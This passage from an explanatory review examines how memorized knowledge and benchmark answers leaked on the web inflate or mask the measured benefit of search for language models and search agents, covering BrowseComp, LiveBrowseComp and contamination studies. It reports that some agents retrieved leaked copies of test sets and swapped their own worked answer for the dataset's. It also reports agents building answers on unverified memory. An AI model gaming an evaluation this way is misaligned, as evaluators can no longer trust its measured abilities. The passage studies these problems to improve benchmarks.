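| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

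With expansion, recall on unmatched claims was lower than the score without expansion on all claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion consistently helped only if the passage already contained the evidence. But they did not score searches without expansion separately on the unmatched claims, which may be harder to search for by any method.

About 76% of FEVER claims were matched with Query2doc. If, hypothetically, BM25 alone had a recall of 35.0 on those claims and 18.5 on the rest, its average would be the reported 31.0. Expansion would then have added 5.5 points on matched claims and 5.3 on unmatched ones, so stored knowledge of the evidence would have made almost no difference to the gain.

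Some of their other results also contradict the conclusion. With HyDE on FEVER, four of the seven models had higher recall on unmatched claims than Contriever without expansion had on all claims.

Abe and colleagues divided questions from question-answering datasets by whether Llama 3 8B gave the exact reference answer, then scored each group with and without query expansion. The table shows how much Query2doc changed nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

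| | Model did not know the answer | Model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA, BM25 | +3.2 | +3.9 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | −1.9 | +0.3 |

With BM25, most of the benefit remained when the model didn't know the answer. A passage that names the wrong author can still contain words such as "novel" and "thriller" that would help a keyword search. On Natural Questions, a method that only rephrases the question improved BM25 by 3.8 points in both groups, probably because rephrasing requires little knowledge of the answer.

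With Contriever, expansion helped on known questions and hurt on unknown ones. The average for Natural Questions therefore depends on what share of the answers the model knows. If the effect in each group stayed the same, Query2doc would lower the average score for a model that knew less than about 48% of the answers and raise it for one that knew more.

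## Search agents that already know the answer

Stored knowledge also raises scores on benchmarks built for search agents. OpenAI released the best-known of these, BrowseComp, in 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure information on the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One published example, whose answer is Plastic Man, asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. Many characters fit each clue, so searching for any single clue returns too many candidates.

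According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers also checked that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could solve the questions.

But questions that are easy to check also favor a model that guesses well. If a model can guess Plastic Man from the clues, it needs only one or two searches to confirm that he fits them.

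### BrowseComp without search

Smaller models still can't answer these questions from memory. *DeepStress* (2026) tested small OpenAI models and several open search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document collection. Without search, none scored above 2%, while GPT-5-mini reached 69% on HotpotQA.

Larger models do much better without tools. Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, turned off all tools and gave six recent models four attempts at each BrowseComp question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest of the six, at 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax reached 73.0% and DeepSeek reached 69.8% on the same measure, gains of 28.5 and 49.4 points.

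This measure, pass@4, counts a question as correct if any of the four attempts succeeds. That raises the scores of models that guess, and the closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain. MiniMax's average accuracy lies between about 11%, if it got each question counted as correct right only once, and 44.5%, if it got them right every time. Its usual BrowseComp score with search, 60.4%, is an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 44.5%.

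Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because Fan and colleagues switched off DeepSeek's reasoning mode in the closed-book test but left it on for the GLM and Kimi models. Some of DeepSeek's large gain from tools may therefore come from reasoning.

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with search and 24.0% closed-book, with no tools and no thinking. Anthropic believes that some BrowseComp answers leaked online and probably entered the model's pretraining data. It also found that in some of the long closed-book responses, the model worked through the possibilities using general knowledge, which it could do without having memorized the answer. In responses of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% of answers were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper limit on memorization than the 24.0%.

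A correct closed-book answer can come from a leaked question, knowledge of the facts, or deduction. Fan and colleagues argue that broad knowledge is enough to solve even uncontaminated questions. This is plausible, but their closed-book test can't distinguish between these causes. Scores with search may also be inflated, because agents sometimes find web pages that contain the test questions and answers, as Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Search-Time Data Contamination*.

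Developers more often publish scores both with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. A June 2026 table from R&D World lists 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them for Claude Mythos 5, 49.8% and 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 41.4% and 52.2% for GPT-5.5. For BrowseComp, the table has only scores with search. Moonshot reported a BrowseComp score of 92.1% for its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, which tracks benchmark results. Without a closed-book result for the same model, nobody can work out how much search contributed to a score like that.

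### Search with the evidence removed

Fan and colleagues next tested what agents do when a search can't find the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which labels the documents that support each answer, and removed those documents from the search index, leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. The table shows pass@4, and the last column gives the fall as a share of the closed-book score.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | Search without evidence (%) | Relative fall |
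|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 65% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 60% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 86% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 69% |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 76% |

Every model did worse with this search engine than with none. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and struggle when they find no confirmation.

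The results fit a different explanation at least as well. An agent searching only to confirm its first guess could have kept that guess, and its score would have stayed near the closed-book level. These agents instead abandoned many correct answers when they found no support for them. Abandoning an unsupported answer is often sensible on the open web, because some page should support the correct answer to a BrowseComp question.

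The remaining documents were also unusually misleading. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to break each question into about seven simpler queries and collected Google results for them. These pages often match one or two clues, so they can point an agent to wrong candidates. Similarly, on PopQA, GPT-3 failed most of the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer. The new experiment shows that bad search results can make an agent fail questions it could already answer, but it doesn't show that successful searches merely confirm what the agent knew.

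The prompts probably widened the gap. The closed-book prompt instructed models to commit to a candidate that fitted most clues, while the default search prompt called for rigorous research and cross-checked sources. An agent following the search prompt would have had good reason to drop an unsupported guess.

### Where the queries come from

Fan and colleagues studied how agents search when the evidence is available by tracing where the key information in each query first appeared. A query is model-originated if the information appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it appeared first in a search result. For example, a search for the number of episodes in Plastic Man's TV show would be model-originated if the model had produced the character's name on its own, and retrieval-originated if the name had come from a page about comic-book heroes.

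More than half of the queries from each of the four models tested were model-originated. That share grew as the search went on, reaching 70% to 80%, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

Both measures can understate how much an agent relies on what it retrieves. A model may read several pages and infer a candidate that appears in none of them. The next query then counts as model-originated, although the pages led to it. The evidence-use rate counts retrievals rather than questions, so if an agent retrieves the same document five times and uses it once, its rate may be only 20%. The rate also excludes evidence that an agent uses more than three rounds after retrieving it.

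The length of the searches is stronger evidence that agents guess some answers and search only to check them. On BrowseComp, agents finished a large cluster of questions in very few turns. That cluster mostly disappeared when Fan and colleagues tested the agents on questions about recent facts.

### Questions about the previous 90 days

Those questions make up LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 that Fan and colleagues built to put the answers beyond what models know. They made it as follows:

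1. Software collected recent events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. It removed events older than 90 days, well-known events and facts that might still change.
2. Trained annotators wrote multi-step questions around the remaining events, each with at least one clue from the previous 90 days.
3. Reviewers checked the evidence and looked for other valid answers. They also searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found enough of them.
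4. Three other people tried to solve each question with web search. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped it as too easy.

A question can include a recent clue but have an older answer. One question describes a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks in what year a similar flaw affected an email marketing tool (2020). Stored knowledge could still help with the second half of that question, and a model could guess the year. But closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model tested, so stored knowledge rarely produces the whole answer.

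A separate group of people solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time on both. The agents did much worse on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. The table gives their average accuracy over four attempts with search.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
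| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues describe the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points. The average drop is 28.6 points, but DeepSeek v3.2 lost only 13.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23.1.

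### How much of the drop comes from stored answers

The models with the highest closed-book scores showed little sign of losing the most, though they should have if stored answers caused the drop. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score, 44.5%, and lost 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 scored 23.3% and lost 34.1 points.

The gain formula gives a rough estimate of how much stored answers contributed. If search corrects the same share of unknown answers on both benchmarks and never makes the model lose an answer it knew, GLM 5.1's LiveBrowseComp score implies that search corrects about 34% of the questions it would otherwise miss. The model already knew 23.3% of the BrowseComp answers, so it should score about 49% there, 15 points above its LiveBrowseComp score. Its actual lead was 34 points, so under these assumptions stored answers explain less than half of it.

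By the same calculation, stored answers explain about half of the drop for four of the other five models with published closed-book scores, and nearly all of it for MiniMax. These estimates are too high, because pass@4 overstates how many questions a model answers correctly in a single attempt.

Partial knowledge could explain some of the rest. A model that can't name the answer may still know which school, film or company a clue describes, and can start its search there. LiveBrowseComp would remove part of that advantage as well.

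The new questions may also be harder for the agents' search tools, because new pages have had less time to appear in search indexes and attract links from other sites. Fan and colleagues used only one search service and acknowledge that another might give different results. The choice matters even on the older questions. In BrowseComp tests by the model-access company OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5's score ranged from 82.2% to 89.0% across three search services.

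Similar human solve rates make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. People might get around a poor search index more easily than models, for example by browsing the latest entries on a film site. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which used BBC News stories from February 2026, found that models with web search can struggle to retrieve correct information about current events. It doesn't show whether they would do better on older news.

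### Whether the rankings change

Fan and colleagues also argue that BrowseComp rankings don't reliably predict performance on new facts. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. BrowseComp rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with those on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 with those on LiveBrowseComp.

With only 11 models, that difference could easily be chance. The scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.77 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2, which ranks last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp, accounts for most of the disagreement, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.92. Several other models also change rank, but many of their scores are close together, and with 335 questions each score could be off by a few points.

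DeepSeek v3.2 beat GLM 5.0 by 9.1 points on LiveBrowseComp, but a later benchmark did not reproduce this lead. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on information that appeared after January 1, 2026. On the English questions, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 23.0% and GLM 5.0 scored 39.2%.

The two tests set different search limits, which could account for part of the reversal. Fan and colleagues allowed 250 steps per question, while Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls. The lower limit hurt some models badly. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. A low score on new questions can therefore reflect a low search limit as well as a lack of stored knowledge.

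EvoBrowseComp confirms that recent facts sharply reduce closed-book scores. Most of the 12 models scored below 5% without tools. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese without tools, and 46.2% and 38.3% with them. But the questions include older clues, which may help a model with broad knowledge deduce or guess some answers.

### Knowledge as part of skilled search

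Many developers accept agents that base their searches on their own guesses. *Seer* (2026) describes research agents as systems that combine stored knowledge with information from tools. The prompt in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) tells the agent to assess what it already knows and to search only when it needs evidence. In *SOAR* (2026), the agent labels information as internal or external, so it can still use stored knowledge but that use is visible.

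OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* page likewise describes forming hypotheses, discarding bad ones, and searching as necessary for solving these questions. A person who knows comics would approach the Plastic Man question the same way. For someone who wants a correct answer, a good guess that the agent verifies is better than a long search from scratch.

This defence accurately describes good searching, but it doesn't make BrowseComp a good measure of how well an agent finds unfamiliar facts. An agent whose broad memory gives it the right hypothesis on an old question can still have nothing to start from on a new one.

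OpenRouter also considers BrowseComp hard to shortcut through memorization, because the questions need several rounds of live search. Claude Mythos Preview's 24.0% closed-book score shows that this is too optimistic, but OpenRouter's own results show that search contributes a great deal. With one search service, Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% when limited to one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. If the model had already settled on most of the answers, a few turns should have been enough to confirm them. It may still have used some of the later turns to check remembered candidates one by one.

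A more detailed study suggests that the risk comes from guesses that an agent never checks. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,350 searches by five agents on BrowseComp and two other benchmarks. They used a language model to trace each part of a query or answer to the question or to an earlier search result, and treated any part that it traced to neither as prior knowledge. Its links agreed well with those that people marked in 100 searches.

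They then scored each search on how it organized its evidence, how many of the question's clues it used, and how much the answer relied on unverified prior knowledge. On two sets of questions whose clues can be checked separately, correct searches outscored incorrect ones by the same agent in 84% and 86% of pairs. When Sang and colleagues instead counted prior knowledge used anywhere in the search, the figures fell to 78% and 77%. Prior knowledge that only helped choose a query was therefore a weaker sign of an incorrect search than prior knowledge that supported the final answer. These are correlations, and agents may rely on memory more often when a question is hard.

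In one BrowseComp search, an agent built on Qwen3-32B connected the clues to Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic without any evidence. It kept collecting information about them even after retrieving facts that contradicted the question. Other agents used unverified knowledge that happened to be correct, and BrowseComp gives such answers the same credit as ones backed by documents.

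## Test answers found on the web during evaluation

During evaluation, an agent with web access may retrieve a page derived from the test set, such as a copy of the benchmark that includes the answers. This is called search-time contamination. An ordinary page that states the answer doesn't count, because the agent is supposed to find such pages.

A web page that leaks test answers during evaluation inflates the measured gain from retrieval because it raises only the open-book score. Answers the model stored during pretraining shrink the measured gain instead.

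If a benchmark has both memorized test questions and answers leaked on the web, their effects on the measured gain from search can cancel out. Suppose that without either problem, a model answers 20% of the questions from memory and search corrects half of the rest, for a score of 60%. Memorized test questions raise the closed-book score to 40%, and ordinary search again corrects half of the rest, which brings the score to 70%. Leaked pages then supply answers to another 10% of the questions, all of which the agent would otherwise have missed, for a final score of 80%. The measured gain from search is 40 percentage points in both cases, although the two problems have raised both the closed-book score and the score with search by 20 points.

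| | Closed-book | Open-book | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Memorized questions only | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Leaked pages only | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Both problems | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

When memorization and leaked pages both affect the results, both scores are 20 points too high, so the measured gain is still correct. If researchers blocked the leaked pages but did not correct for memorization, the measured gain would fall to 30 points, which is too low.

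### Copies of benchmarks in agents' logs

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI checked the logs of three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They used Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name.

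All three agents retrieved pages containing test answers for about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam. The rate was 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA and 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA, so the study's overall figure of about 3% is too high for SimpleQA. In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the dataset. Access to the official files for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA is restricted, but other people had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep test data out of training.

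On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored over 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points on the 3.4% of questions that were contaminated, the overall score would fall by only about half a point.

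The true effect could be larger, because the check misses copies on every other site. It can also flag the wrong pages. For Humanity's Last Exam, it matches the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

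In another test, the agents could use only pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, but the drop doesn't measure how much leaked copies had helped, because the restriction also removed legitimate newer pages. On GPQA, even turning search off changed scores little.

### Three levels of leakage

A page can reveal that a benchmark exists without containing any of its answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore separated three levels of leakage. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions.

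| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that points to a benchmark or exam site | A list of address patterns, such as dataset names and Quizlet |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, as a share of the question's length |
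| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the page and looks for both |

The metadata level is too broad to show contamination. Its patterns include the words "test" and "question", so an article about a blood test could match. It flagged 30% to 74% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and the agent did better on the flagged questions in four datasets but worse in two.

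The question-context level doesn't suit retrieval benchmarks, because it includes the article the question was written from. An agent that finds the Wikipedia page behind a Natural Questions item has found the gold evidence, as it should. On these benchmarks, only a match at the explicit-answer level is clearly a fault. Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the cases flagged at that level on MedQA as real leaks. On a sample from Medbullets, the detector found 83% of the leaks, with no false positives.

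The next table shows how often Tongyi Deep Research found an explicit answer, with its accuracy with and without search.

| Dataset | Questions with answer found | Without search | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 |
| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |
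| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has by far the most leaks. The agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly and about 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally difficult, the leaks added about 2.5 points to the overall score, a sixth of the gain from search. If search would not otherwise have helped on the leaked questions, the leaks added about 5 points.

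Wang and colleagues state that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions without a metadata match. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. The agent found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, so those answers can't have added more than about 2 points to the overall score unless the detector missed some.

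In the logs for MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time at the step when it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. The rise is partly artificial, because the researchers counted steps without a provisional answer as wrong.

Leaked answers add little to the measured gain from search if the model already knows them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only two points higher with search (99%) than without it (97%).

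Valyu, an agent that searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, the researchers found leaks for 65 of 100 questions, though they also report 78%. If the pages counted as leaks were the original abstracts, Valyu had found the intended evidence rather than a copy of the test.

### Test questions in fixed collections

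Researchers usually test the classic datasets with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is unlikely to contain test questions with their answers. Larger datastores built from web pages can contain quiz sites and old exams.

*Atlas* (2022) measured this leakage in a system that searched web text and Wikipedia to answer MMLU questions. The researchers examined retrieved passages that had a stretch of text in common with the question, at least 75% as long as the question itself, and estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked. Removing the suspect passages lowered the score from 56.4% to 55.8%, so the leaks had changed the result for about one in five of the leaked questions.

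Builders of large datastores usually remove passages that closely resemble a test item. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens called MassiveDS. Filtering all of it for each experiment would have cost too much, so they first retrieved a large number of passages for each question and then filtered those. Their standard filter for question answering uses Jaccard similarity:

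$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of 13-word runs in the question and the passage. The filter removes a passage if $J$ is at least 80%.

This filter can't catch a short question inside a longer passage. A 256-word passage contains 244 runs of 13 words and a 20-word question contains only 8, so $J$ is about 3% even if the passage includes the whole question and its answer. "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" has only eight words, so it has no 13-word runs.

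Shao and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any passage that shared eight consecutive words with the test data. Scores on Natural Questions barely changed, which they attribute to the datastore containing few of its questions. The stricter filter provides better evidence than the standard one, but it would still miss paraphrases.

The clearest evidence of an inflated retrieval gain comes from live web search. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Google search results. To remove leaks, they blocked Hugging Face and deleted every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question.

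| Benchmark | No retrieval | Google, unfiltered | Google, filtered | Gain before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 4.2 → 1.6 points |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 6.6 → 3.0 points |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 3.4 → 2.0 points |

Filtering removed more than half of the gain on MMLU and MMLU Pro. Some of the deleted paragraphs may have been legitimate, such as those that quoted the same legal definition as the question, so leaks may account for slightly less of the gain than this suggests. The change on GPQA amounts to about six questions.

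Filtering changed scores much less when models used fixed datastores. When Lyu and colleagues filtered the sources for their own 380-billion-word collection, scores fell slightly on MMLU and MMLU Pro but rose on GPQA and MATH. Fang and colleagues found that their MMLU gain hardly changed when they removed matching documents. A search engine may be better at finding the exact wording of a question, and therefore at finding copies of the test.

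### Searches restricted by date

Researchers also try to prevent leaks by limiting a search to pages published before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

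A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained enough information to strongly infer the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated it directly. The rates for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%. A question counts toward these rates if even one of about 100 pages leaks the outcome, so an agent that opens only a few pages would encounter fewer leaks.

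Leaks got through in several ways. One site published a database of missile launches in 2017 and kept updating it until 2023. A 2016 article's list of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so a second check of the page's stated date would not have caught it.

The researchers then had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 of the outcomes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without retrieval, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer itself.

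On these 93 questions, all of the apparent benefit of retrieval came from leaks. But El Lahib and colleagues chose the questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so leaks would probably have a smaller average effect on other questions. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

Date filters probably exclude copies of a benchmark more reliably than they exclude news. Website owners often add news to old pages, whereas a copied dataset usually has its own page, published after the benchmark. Date filters still depend on correct dates, and Perplexity's filter, which Han and colleagues used, can let through undated pages.

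Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that, even with a perfect date filter, today's search engines rank old pages using what became important later. When they searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest using simple keyword ranking or older embedding models instead, but either may retrieve worse results.

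### Keeping leaked pages out

Blocking known sites is easy, but it works only for sites on the list. In one log, Tongyi Deep Research took its answer from Chegg, a homework-help site. A longer list would block more copies but also more legitimate pages, since sites such as GitHub host useful documents as well as datasets.

Filtering retrieved text works on any site, but word-matching rules have the same weaknesses here as in searches of training data. A language model can judge whether a page pairs the question with its answer, though the one Wang and colleagues used missed about a sixth of the leaks in their check.

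Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters and publishing the agents' logs so that others can look for leaks. They also warn that published logs can spread the test questions further.

A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of pages that every agent searches. It makes results repeatable and lets researchers inspect every page, but it also preserves any leaked pages that its builders collected. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. Such a search could easily bring in a copy of the question, so builders need to screen for copies. Freezing the corpus also doesn't prevent models from using answers they learned in training.

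Newer versions of BrowseComp use document collections that were not built around the questions. *CORE* (2026) describes one that runs the BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a general web corpus of 553 million documents. This avoids collecting pages by searching for the answers, but such a corpus can still contain copies of the test.

Another version uses English Wikipedia as it stood on November 1, 2023. BrowseComp didn't exist until 2025, so this snapshot can't contain a copy of it. But this version has only 232 questions, less than a fifth of the original set. Even a web snapshot older than TriviaQA could include the quiz sites that its questions came from.

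## Benchmarks and scoring methods that separate memory from retrieval

Blocking leaked pages does not stop a model from using answers it learned in training. To separate those answers from retrieved ones, researchers have rescored existing datasets, changed the facts being tested, written questions about unpublished documents, and had every system search the same collection.

### Scoring every question with and without retrieval

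The easiest remedy is to run each existing question with and without retrieval and count the four possible outcomes. This invented test of 1,000 questions shows how much information the totals can leave out.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 380 | 280 |
| Right only without retrieval | 20 | 120 |
| Right only with retrieval | 270 | 370 |
| Wrong both times | 330 | 230 |
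| Closed-book accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Open-book accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Retrieval gain | 25 points | 25 points |

Systems A and B have the same closed-book and open-book scores, and therefore the same gain. But retrieval corrects 45% of A's wrong answers and 62% of B's, and it makes 5% of A's correct answers wrong and 30% of B's. B would score about 62% and A about 45% on equally searchable facts that neither model knew, but A is safer for questions the models mostly know already.

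Some movement between the four groups is due to chance. A question that a model gets right half the time will land in each group equally often, even if the passages have no effect. Researchers can estimate this noise by comparing two closed-book runs in the same way.

### Dropping questions that a model already knows

Many researchers remove questions that a model can answer from memory instead of counting them separately. This creates a bias if they keep only the questions one model failed and then use them to test other models.

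Suppose two models each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory. Both answer the same 300 correctly, each answers another 100 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 500. Retrieval corrects half of each model's misses and doesn't change any correct answers.

| Questions kept | A closed-book | A open-book | B closed-book | B open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
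| The 600 that A missed | 0% | 50% | 17% | 58% |
| The 500 that both missed | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Models A and B are equally good, but B appears 8 points better on the questions that A missed. If researchers keep only the questions that both models missed, the scores are tied again. But researchers would have to repeat the filtering for every new model, and the test would shrink each time.

SimpleQA is an example of selection by failure, because its makers collected questions that GPT-4 models got wrong. *iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 500 questions each from SimpleQA, HotpotQA and its own benchmark about topics in the news. The table gives closed-book accuracy, followed by the gain from reading one page of search results.

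| Model | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | iAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0%, +50.0 | 57.4%, +12.6 | 58.4%, +6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4%, +48.3 | 45.6%, +8.1 | 35.6%, +17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19.6%, +53.4 | 50.0%, +15.4 | 48.6%, +15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.2%, +60.8 | 42.0%, +12.8 | 43.2%, +16.0 |

None of these four models is from OpenAI, but all do badly on SimpleQA without search, so models from different companies seem to miss many of the same questions. The average gain from search is more than four times as large on SimpleQA as on HotpotQA. Part of that difference comes from how SimpleQA's questions were selected, but they are also easier to answer from a single page, whereas HotpotQA questions need two.

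Filtering also leaves questions that are harder for the retriever. On PopQA, the top retrieved paragraph contained the answer far less often for questions GPT-3 had missed than for those it had answered correctly. The filtered score is therefore a fair measure of how often retrieval fills gaps in one model's knowledge, but a poor estimate of how the system would do on an average question. The four-way count gives the same measure and shows how many correct answers become wrong with retrieval.

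### Checking whether the retrieved text was enough

A correct answer after retrieval may still have come from memory. Sufficient-context analysis also checks whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question.

Mallen and colleagues' PopQA results allow a rough version. The next table breaks down the 41% of questions that GPT-3 answered correctly with retrieval.

| Answer in the paragraph? | Right without retrieval? | Share of all questions | Likely source of the correct answer |
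|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 15% | The paragraph |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | The paragraph, memory or both |
| No | Yes or no | 6% | Memory, inference or a guess |

Only about 15 of the 41 points clearly came from retrieval. For nearly half of the correct answers, the information was in both the model and the paragraph, so comparing final answers cannot show which source the model used.

Searching a document for the answer string is only a rough test of whether the document is sufficient to answer the question. It accepts pages that mention the answer in another context and misses pages that only imply it. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues therefore had people mark the documents that contain the final answer, even if only implicitly. If the answer is that an author has seven publications, a web page listing all seven is sufficient even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it.

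### Comparing output probabilities

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, compare the model's probabilities instead of its answers. They run a model on a question with and without the retrieved passages and measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$Z = \sum_i P_{\text{rag}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rag}}(i)}{P_{\text{para}}(i)}$$

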